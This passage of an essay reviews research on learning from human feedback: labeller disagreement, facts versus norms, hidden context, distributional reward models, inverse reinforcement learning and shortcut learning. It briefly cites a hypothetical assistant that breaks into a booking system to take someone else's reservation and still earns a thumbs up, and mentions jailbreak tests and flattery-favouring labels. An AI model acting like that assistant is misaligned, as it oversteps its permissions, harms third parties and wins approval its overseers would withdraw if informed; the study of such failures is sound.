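ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A real toxicity model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73, almost exactly the ideal classifier's score. By this estimate, a better learner could hardly have scored higher, because many people will disagree with any single verdict on a contested comment. Gordon and colleagues argue that a "natural but misleading analogy" with classic machine-learning tasks has hidden the problem.

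They are right about the size of the effect, but the losses in the table look more like a gradual range than two separate groups. The photographs lose about 9 points, and adult content loses about 12 points more than the photographs. Some of the scores are also uncertain, such as the one for credibility, which comes from 26 people judging 50 articles. When the team checked the method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, the correction closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured with single answers and accuracy measured with people's usual answers. Some of what the method counts as stable disagreement may therefore still be carelessness.

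### Facts and norms

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge an item differently when asked about a rule instead of a fact, even if that fact alone determines whether the rule is broken. This would be closer to a difference in kind than ordinary disagreement, which comes in degrees.

The team invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a list of restrictions on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the team took 2,000 existing photographs or snippets of text. Twenty people recruited online judged each item under each of two conditions.

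In the factual condition, people saw no rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers recorded a violation if someone reported any of them. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

The factual condition produced more violations than the condition in which people judged the rule, in all four settings. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, rising to 63% of the meals that had divided the factual group. People judging the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

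The gap remained in a third condition, which asked about the features but explained the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The team ran this condition because people in the normative condition might simply have known more about the situation, and a lot of bare skin means something different at the office than at a party. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the reasons.

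The researchers then trained ordinary image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on normative verdicts about new items. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would have from scrambling 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while switching to normative labels improved it by 5.5%, although these results varied considerably between runs.

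Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. Suppose a building bans large dogs, and a labeller thinks there is a 60% chance that most people would call a particular dog "large". If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the labeller should answer "large" whenever the chance exceeds 50%. If wrongly reporting a violation is twice as bad as missing one, the threshold rises to two thirds, and the same labeller should let the dog in. If that were the whole explanation, a developer could repair a model trained on factual labels by raising its threshold for reporting a violation. This may be harder in practice, since the team found that variation in people's factual judgements did not correspond closely to variation in their verdicts.

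Given this result, a model trained on labels derived from a checklist would probably judge AI behaviour more harshly than one trained on people's direct verdicts. For example, a developer might ask labellers whether the laptop assistant deleted a file and whether it gave enough warning, and then derive the label "undesired" from their answers.

The experiment is awkward support for the different-problem view, though, because three of its four settings used photographs. The gap it found was between two questions about the same picture, not between pictures and conduct. Standard networks also did better, with no change to how they learn, once labellers were asked the question that the model would later have to answer. A similar gap could well appear in medicine. If a protocol required surgery for every large tumour, a doctor who knew this might be slower to call a borderline tumour large.

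### What comparisons leave out

Better questions help less when labellers want different things. Suppose a laptop assistant can clear out old files at once (reply A) or ask before it deletes anything (reply B). For 60% of labellers, A saves a minute, which is a gain of 1 compared with B. The other 40% keep important things in untidy places, and A costs them 5. The average effect of choosing A is

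$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4,$$

so B is better on average. But 60% of the comparisons favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the best-fitting score for A is higher than B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. More labels would only make this result more certain, and it would be the same if the minority lost 500 instead of 5.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but isn't in the model's input. Here it is how the person stores files. It can also be the labeller's income, a passing mood, or the instructions given to a particular batch of labellers. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training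 on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data in which labellers compare all pairs equally often, a standard reward model in such cases ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others, so adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. For example, a third reply, C, might ask permission through a long questionnaire. The 60% group ranks the replies A, B, C, and the 40% group ranks them B, C, A. A scores 0.6, because 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. B scores 0.7, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. Adding C therefore moves B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about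 A and B and nobody prefers C to B.

The majority could get its way by lying. If the 60% group claimed to prefer the questionnaire to the short question, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win again. People who judge an assistant they will later use have something to gain from misreporting their preferences, while people who label snakes usually gain nothing from mislabelling them. This incentive isn't unique to judgements of AI behaviour, since a restaurant owner has the same kind of motive when rating a competitor.

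Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. If people instead reported the size of each gain or loss on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would correctly estimate the average of −1.4. But it would also give great influence to anyone who exaggerates, and the team warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

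### Methods for divided labellers

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reply. It predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

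where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model expects 92% of people to choose A. If both are 2, it expects 64%.

The team tested this on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic. Labellers had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half, but the models were not shown which instruction applied. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 53% for one trained on both. The method therefore detected that information was missing, even though the researchers had not specified what it was.

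They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful reply. A conventional reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 25% of cases. One of the distributional models did so in 32% of cases when the team compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each reply's range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the conventional model. The improvement depended on comparing these low-end scores, which a developer could do with any model that outputs a range.

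In the laptop example, a 60–40 split between A and B could mean that the choice is close for everybody or that it matters enormously to some people. Comparisons with other replies may help distinguish these cases, but the proof about comparisons still applies, so the method cannot reliably detect that the minority loses 5.

The more recent methods that use disagreement, ResponseRank (2025) and the diffusion model by Wang and colleagues (2026), improved scores by only a few points, and not on every test. RewardBench 2 may understate the value of these methods, because its safety prompts have fairly settled answers.

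A more direct approach is a personalised reward model, which takes information about the user as an extra input and so reveals some of the hidden context. If it identified everyone's habits correctly, the assistant could choose A for the 60% and B for the rest, for an average gain of 0.6 over choosing B for everybody. This works well for preferences about one's own files. It is less useful when a decision also affects other people, such as whether an assistant should help somebody write an insulting post about a neighbour. Satisfying the user is not enough there, because the neighbour has a stake too.

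*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method designed for shared decisions. The system learns to predict each labeller separately. A developer then decides who should sit on a jury, for instance by reserving half of the seats for people with a certain background. The system repeatedly draws labellers who fit this description, predicts their individual verdicts and combines them into one. The developer has to choose the jury's makeup explicitly, whereas in a majority vote it depends on who happened to sign up for the labelling work. But a jury that mirrored the laptop users would still favour A, and the developer can't determine from the labels alone whether to give the minority more seats.

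### Would a medical diagnosis need the same methods?

None of these methods is special in the strict sense, because nothing in their mathematics depends on conduct. Hidden context can also affect medical labels, since two doctors may read the same scan differently when only one has seen the patient's history. A hospital could give each possible diagnosis a range of scores, predict each doctor's opinion separately, or assemble a jury of specialists. These methods should be about as useful there if the labels were equally contested.

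The cases differ in what a developer can assume about the disagreement. When doctors disagree, a later operation may reveal which of them was right, and the developer can then give more weight to doctors with a good record. Even without such a check, a method like Dawid and Skene's can estimate each doctor's error rate by assuming that every case has one correct answer. That assumption can do damage when labellers are judging conduct. Suppose three of ten labellers consistently object when an assistant jokes about their religion, and the other seven never do. The method would tend to estimate high error rates for the three and give their answers less weight.

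Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote both the experiment on facts and norms and the work on hidden context, thinks norms are different because they lack a correct answer. In Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, he contrasts them with predicting the pixels of an image. People might argue about how to measure the error, but they would agree on the right pixels. He says there is no externally defined answer to whether it is *good* for the pixels to move left or right, so one has to ask who built the system and what they want it to do.

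A defender of the same-problem view can reply that image classifiers also apply human categories. Volkov and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, because a photograph doesn't settle the question. Hadfield-Menell gives this reply some support in the same interview, where he describes a labelled data set such as ImageNet as a representation of an objective. If the important distinction is between predicting measurements and applying categories that people chose, then classifying images and judging behaviour both belong in the second group.

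That reply succeeds for the learning problem, but conventions about objects are much easier to settle than conventions about what an assistant should do. Volkov and colleagues dealt with toy guns by adding a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations, so anyone who disagrees about them can filter them out. A tag would not help the laptop's owner, because the assistant must either delete the files or ask first. A better model could predict very accurately that 60% of people want one thing and 40% the other, but somebody would still have to decide what the assistant should do.

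## What people label and what they want

Even a labeller who never contradicts herself can give labels that don't reflect what she wants. Suppose one person labels all the laptop logs and approves whenever the assistant frees up space quickly, without checking which files it deleted. A model could learn to predict her approval perfectly without learning that she would want some of those files back.

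Anca Dragan gives a similar example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees only that she has a table, so she gives a thumbs up.

The strongest theoretical case for treating this as a different problem rests on the gaps between what people label and what they want. A label is evidence of what a person wants, but it also reflects what she noticed, what she believed and what she got wrong. A model can get better at predicting her labels without getting better at separating her wants from her mistakes. Steiner had already distinguished better-than-label generalisation from the other kinds. The stronger theoretical claim is that no amount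 of data on people's behaviour could produce better-than-label generalisation.

### A complete table of behaviour

One approach to AI safety is to watch what people say and do, infer what they want, and help them get it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed a simplified version of this problem, which he called the "easy goal inference problem". It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks even this version is far from solved.

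Suppose a table listed every label a person would ever give, in both familiar and strange situations. Supervised learning would have nothing left to do, because a program could predict her labels perfectly by looking them up. But if she plays chess badly, a program that follows the table will play just as badly. To win games for her, it would have to know that she was trying to win and that giving away her queen was a mistake.

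Christiano concludes that even a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour only lets a system imitate her. To do better than she does, the system needs a model of her mistakes, which determines which parts of her behaviour it should keep and which it should drop. Ordinary training can't choose this model, because it selects whatever predicts best, and a wrong account of her mistakes may predict her behaviour as well as the right one. He also doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing their behaviour completely.

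Maxwell argued that anyone who builds human-level AI will have solved generalisation along the way. Christiano largely agrees about prediction, since he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well. He is concerned about what will still be missing at that point.

He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another may be such a task. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

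### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known attempt to learn directly what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that much of this work aims only to imitate people, which could at best match human performance.

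The researcher has to assume something about how rewards lead to actions, and usually assumes noisy rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often but make random slips. For a choice between two options, the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry rule, with the values of the options in place of the scores. Standard reward models therefore already contain a crude model of the human, in which all mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value grows.

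Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explain why finding someone's reward function is harder than predicting her actions. Machine learning is good at predicting recorded signals, such as labels or actions. It is less useful for inferring hidden variables, which appear in a model but never in the data. A developer can compare a predicted label with the real one, but no data set contains the true value of a hidden variable to check an inference against.

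In one example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that models her goal correctly could reach 100%, but a few small errors in how it models her pursuit of that goal would bring its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the more accurate system would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about what she wants.

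The other main example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and the researcher wants to infer how much she values having the paper finished. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, because she gains nothing by waiting, but Alice puts it off until the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on Alice's behaviour. The first assumed that she chose rationally, with random slips. After six idle days, it gave a high probability that she valued the finished paper at less than 1. Even after she wrote the paper on day nine, its average estimate of that value was little higher than at the start. The second model allowed for Alice giving too much weight to immediate effort, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care. Both models used the same nine days of behaviour, so the difference came entirely from their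 assumptions about her.

Richer data might expose a wrong account of what someone wants, since a person studying for an exam behaves differently from one reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but warn against relying on it, because a more accurate account doesn't always predict better. For a long time, crude statistical models of word sequences predicted text better than models based on what linguists know about sentence structure.

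Kobalczyk (2025) warns of a related problem in reward models for language models. If the reward models learn only from statistical associations, they are prone to pick up features that merely accompany what users prefer. Developers can try to fix this with more data, such as examples of long answers that are bad. The theoretical results on wants and mistakes, by contrast, concern explanations that more data could never tell apart.

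### Three explanations of one choice

Suppose a person always picks option A over option B. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, split any explanation of such behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which represents what she wants. The other is a planner, which represents how she turns wants into actions and includes all of her biases. At least three combinations fit her choices exactly:

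| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values most |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the option she values least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes A out of fixed habit |

Every choice she makes has a probability of 1 under all three explanations, so someone who starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third will still do so after watching a thousand choices. But an assistant choosing for her should pick A if she is rational, B if she is perverse, and either if she is indifferent.

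Asking her what she wants won't settle the matter, because her answer is also behaviour. A perverse enough person who wanted B would say she wanted A.

The general proof is just as simple. Let $R$ be the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ everything the person would do. Together, $p$ and $R$ explain the person's behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function meets this condition when paired with a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. Complete knowledge of the person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

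Armstrong and Mindermann also measure how badly an assistant could do as a result, using regret, the amount by which its choice falls short of the best one. In the two-option case, suppose that values can range from −1 to 1. If the assistant picks A when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever option is worth 1. They prove that, without assumptions about the person's rationality, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum.

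### Why simplicity does not help

Ordinary learning overcomes a similar difficulty with a bias towards simple rules. In the example with the numbers from 0 to 18, simplicity favoured the straight-line rule over the cubic one. One more observation would also have exposed the wrong rule, because the two gave different answers for 0. But the rational, perverse and indifferent explanations make the same predictions about everything the person would ever do, so if we use simplicity to choose between them, further data can't help.

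Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they want. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. Every explanation that fits has to reproduce this behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The indifferent explanation needs only that program and a reward of 0 for everything. The rational one needs the program, a few lines that assign a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs and 0 to all others, and an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. The perverse one adds a couple of minus signs to the rational one. If these additions take a few hundred bits, all three explanations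 are close to the minimum length.

Most people would give a fourth account of her, that she wants fairly sensible things and has ordinary human biases. But here too we can reverse all of her wants and make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The resulting explanation is nearly the same length and predicts the same behaviour, so we can't use simplicity to tell a plausible set of wants from its exact opposite.

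Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the three crude ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias in each situation. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture, but the overall argument doesn't need it, because even the shortest possible sensible account would only tie with the crude ones. The results about length also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account takes a single symbol.

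Choosing between explanations that predict the same behaviour requires an assumption beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and by definition nobody can derive it from observing that behaviour. Their example is a spelling bee contestant who has to spell "normative". He begins "N, O, A", swears, calls himself an idiot, reddens and looks at his feet. Anyone watching would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly, a conclusion that depends on assuming that shame is evidence about what a person wants.

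Given such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again, because it is simpler to suppose that most signs of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately. People constantly make these inferences and often agree on them. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

The perverse and indifferent explanations cause little trouble in practice. Assuming that people usually choose what they want is enough to rule them out, and the Bradley–Terry rule already makes that assumption. Less extreme explanations are harder to rule out. Suppose a labeller keeps choosing flattering answers over accurate ones. She may value flattery, or she may not notice the inaccuracies. Both explanations are consistent with her usually choosing what she wants, but an assistant should treat her very differently depending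 on which is right.

Language models have made the problem easier in practice in one respect, because people write a great deal about their own regrets and other people's mistakes, and a model trained on this text can learn which choices people would call mistakes. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it could not know that anyone cared about it. She now says that Gemini, Google's language model, does know such things. Her concern now is that developers train on human feedback instead of this knowledge, and lack a reliable way to make the knowledge the training target.

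Asking the model directly was also unreliable when she gave the talk. She gave the example of asking whether to make people merely think they were happy if making their lives better was too costly. The model answered no when it had to explain its answer, and yes when it only had to answer yes or no. Newer models may be more consistent. Even so, a developer who uses what people write about their mistakes as a guide to what they want is making a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

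### How accurate a model of the person has to be

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong one causes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning. It represents what a person wants as a set of numbers, $\theta$. A researcher watches the person act, assumes a model of how someone with any given $\theta$ would behave, and picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable.

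Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the squared error in $\theta$ more than half its maximum possible value. To prove this, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, except that she would be unusually likely to choose the exact actions in the data if she had one particular set of wants. The researcher interprets those actions in the normal way and infers the wrong wants. The exception covers such a small part of the possible actions that it barely changes her behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have quirks that match a researcher's data so exactly.

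Their second result limits the damage. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value and $\theta^*$ the true one, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

Here $D$ is the average difference between the person's real probabilities of acting and those the model assumes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to changes in $\theta$. If $c$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the squared error.

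The main condition is a smoothness requirement called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a number in $\theta$ makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become better. Many ordinary biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

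They then tested the relationship in simulations. In small grid worlds, an agent chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava traps on the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too much about immediate reward. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the researcher had to infer where the landing pad was. Ten real people also played a version of this game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate them. As the team moved the assumed model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

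This is good news for anyone who wants to improve models of human error, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that the data and a correct model of the person together determine a single $\theta$. In their experiments $\theta$ was one number, such as the position of the pad, and they knew its true value, so they could check whether their model was getting better at describing players who wanted to land there. When a labeller prefers flattering answers, nobody knows the true value, so a developer can't check in the same way whether a model of the labeller's mistakes is improving.

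### Is it enough to predict approval?

An approval-directed agent avoids this difficulty by not inferring wants at all. It estimates how highly a particular person would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A classifier of desired and undesired behaviour comes close to supplying these estimates. It has to predict ratings, which are observable, but needs no theory of the goals behind them. Supporters also expect the agent's failures to be milder. If the person rates actions carelessly, the agent should behave in a mediocre way instead of competently pursuing a wrong goal.

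The ratings still have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse. The agent doesn't know whether it will, but believes the person rating its actions does. If she gives the best action a rating of 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent drives. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.995, so the agent takes the detour.

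A more basic limit of approval is that the agent does only what looks good to the person. In chess it would make the moves she thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. The definition also depends on the person having "considered it at length", but most labellers don't consider an action for long. A model trained on quick ratings will reproduce the mistakes people make when they judge quickly. A developer who wants considered ratings has to collect them or estimate how they would differ from quick ones. If the developer can afford to collect enough considered ratings, this is ordinary supervised learning with more expensive labels.

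A related reply is that reproducing decent people's judgement would be good enough. This is convincing for much of what AI assistants do. If an assistant never did anything to a laptop that a careful and decent person would object to, few owners would ask for a deeper theory of what they want. Christiano's warning about mimicry also applies less strongly to judgements than to actions. A system that copies a person's chess moves plays no better than she does, but Lambert notes that people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. An assistant that looks for answers people would judge good can therefore outperform them, although it inherits the blind spots in their judgement.

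Steiner wanted more than a perfect imitation of people's moral answers, and so would not accept this as a full solution. The disagreement is partly about how ambitious the project should be. Copying decent people's judgement looks adequate for clearing out a hard drive. It looks much less adequate for the long-term decisions about cities and companies that Christiano has in mind, because decent people often turn out to have been wrong about those.

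### Labels that stand in for something else

Defenders of the same-problem view can also point out that ordinary classifiers often learn from labels that stand in for the real target. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a cancer, and miss the 20 faintest cases. A model that reproduces their readings perfectly has 100% accuracy on the labels but misses the same 20 cancers. The radiologists' labels, like the thumbs up for the stolen restaurant table, don't always match the real target.

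The hospital can check the radiologists' labels against biopsies, which give evidence about the tumour that doesn't depend on the radiologists' judgement. A few hundred biopsies would show which cancers the radiologists miss, and the developer could then correct the labels or train on the biopsy results directly.

The closest equivalent for wants is to tell the person what she missed. If the restaurant guest learned how the assistant had got her table, she would probably withdraw her approval, and most people would trust her second answer more than her first. This makes the normative assumption that better-informed answers are closer to what people want, but hardly anyone would reject it. Many of the gaps between labels and wants that developers meet today may arise because people lacked information when they gave the label.

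The method is hard to apply when careful answers also conflict. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If a labeller approves of an action after one fair explanation and objects after another, neither answer can serve as ground truth the way the biopsy does.

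This is the strongest argument so far for treating the problem as different, but it doesn't apply if the aim is only to predict labels, as in ordinary supervised learning. Finding out what people want requires an assumption about their mistakes, and no quantity of labels can replace it. This difficulty arises with wants of any kind, not just with judgements of AI behaviour. A supermarket has the same problem if it tries to learn what its customers would be glad to have bought instead of what they will buy.

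### Models of labeller error in practice

Developers of language models seem to make little use of explicit models of labeller error. Xing (2026) writes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that current training from human feedback typically relies on the plain Bradley–Terry rule, which allows for random errors but not systematic ones. Direct preference optimisation makes the same assumption about choices. Some companies may do more to model labeller error than they publish.

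Researchers have tried to do better in simpler settings. Hong and colleagues describe one attempt to learn people's biases from how they perform several similar tasks. The researchers who made that attempt concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Another project found that an irrational person's behaviour can reveal their goals even better than a perfectly rational person's would, if the researcher knows what kind of irrationality is involved.

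Xing's proposal is about attention. A comparison can be hard because the two replies are almost equally good, or because one is much better but the difference is difficult to see. In his model, the log-odds that a labeller chooses the first reply (the quantity that goes into the sigmoid) are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

$\Delta$ is how much better the first reply is by the labeller's own considered judgement, $\beta$ is how much attention this difference gets, and $\eta$ is any habitual leaning, such as a liking for neat formatting. Suppose $\eta$ is 0. A difference of 0.2 with full attention ($\beta = 1$) gives log-odds of 0.2, so about 55% of labellers choose the better reply. A difference of 4 that labellers hardly notice ($\beta = 0.05$) gives the same 55%. In both cases, a standard reward model would learn that the replies are almost equally good, even though the worse reply in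 the second case might contain a serious but well-hidden error.

Xing proves that no method can separate the three quantities using comparisons alone. Armstrong and Mindermann found much the same obstacle, with the planner in place of attention and habit.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most labellers choose the better reply in each pair. Suppose replies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that 60% of labellers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. If the three pairs appear equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the Bradley–Terry rule puts B first.

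Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two replies is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. If $\beta\Delta$ is 1, Xing's formula gives a minimum of 4 labels. If labellers are a tenth as attentive, the minimum rises to 325.

Xing looked for signs of this in public votes on chatbots. If every chatbot had a single score, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C would sum to the log-odds of A beating C. Among 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2% of the variation (by a weighted measure) broke this pattern, against about 2.5% expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that it could also arise because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question.

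His clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from an existing data set about perception rather than conduct, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Some people's choices responded six times as strongly as others' to the same difference in angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

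Xing suggests that developers record how long labellers take, treat near-even splits on safety questions with suspicion, and look for ways to direct more attention to the comparisons that matter. He did not train a reward model this way, so the practical value of these suggestions is unknown. Kaufmann and colleagues had found no benefit from using response times with text comparisons. If the approach works, it should also work for judgements of tilted bars and faint tumours, because the formula depends on how hard a difference is to see, not on what the labeller is judging.

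## Behaviour unlike the training examples

Even if a labeller sees everything that matters, makes no mistakes and wants exactly what she marks, a model trained on her labels can still fail on a kind of behaviour that none of her examples showed. Maxwell regarded generalising to new situations as the core of the problem, and thought that image classifiers have the same problem. We can test that by comparing how the two kinds of model fail and what fixes them.

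### From 20 to 33

Steiner's example was a model that learns to write numbers in binary from the numbers 0 to 20, and then has to write 33. Suppose its answers have six digits, worth 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right. The number 20 is then 010100 and 33 is 100001. Every number up to 20 is less than 32, so the leftmost digit was 0 in every training example, and the rule "always write 0 there" fits the data perfectly. A model that follows this rule and gets the other digits right will answer 000001, which is 1.

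More training on the same numbers only strengthens the mistake. If the model gives the leftmost 0 a probability of 0.99, the penalty for that digit is about 0.01, and at 0.999 it is about 0.001, so training keeps pushing the probability up. Testing the model on new numbers may not expose the mistake, because the leftmost digit stays 0 up to 31. The model could get all eleven numbers from 21 to 31 right and still get every number from 32 to 63 wrong.

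The rule people have in mind is to halve the number repeatedly and write down the remainders, which works for any number. Steiner thought a model would probably need deliberate design and extra information to find this rule. Maxwell expected training on other tasks to supply such information, and he was right about binary. Current language models were trained on a great deal of text about binary and can write 33 in binary without seeing the 21 examples.

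This is less certain to work for conduct. A model's earlier training would have to contain the rule people mean, and a limited set of labels would have to favour that rule over the alternatives. Suppose none of the thousand laptop logs shows an assistant that can switch off its own activity record. A model that ignores the record then fits every label, just as the constant 0 did.

### Shortcuts in image recognition

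Image classifiers fail this way too. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) retells an old machine-learning parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographers took the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one. The program did extremely well on photographs held back from training, because those came from the same two days. It did badly on new photographs, because it had learned to measure brightness.

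Geirhos and colleagues examined such failures across deep learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and usually on held-out data from the same source, but relies on something other than what the developer intended. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises evidence that image networks tend to learn the easiest features, such as the background or an object's texture, and may classify the same object differently in a different setting. The usual remedies don't work well if all the collected photographs share a bias, such as similar backgrounds.

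Training may not determine which of several rules a model learns, a related problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Suppose a developer trains ten tank detectors that differ only in their random starting weights. All ten score 99% on held-out photographs, but five respond to tanks and five to brightness. The developer can't use the held-out score to choose between them, and a detector picked at random has a 50% chance of being one that responds to brightness.

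Larger and more varied training sets have since made image models much less dependent on familiar backgrounds, but someone with full access to a classifier can usually still find a barely noticeable change to a photograph that makes it give the wrong answer. Maxwell was therefore right that generalising to new situations is a general problem, but his opponents can fairly reply that it may still be unsolved when somebody needs the solution.

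### Recognising cats and rating outcomes

Nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in a video, but people can build a system that learns to recognise them. Soares starts from the idea that they can perhaps do the same for what they value, which is also what makes the same-problem view attractive. He then asks what the training data would look like. A cat recogniser classifies images, which come in a fixed format. The system he imagines uses a model of the world to predict where each available action would lead, and rates the predicted outcomes. It is much less obvious what a labelled outcome is, or how a developer would write one down.

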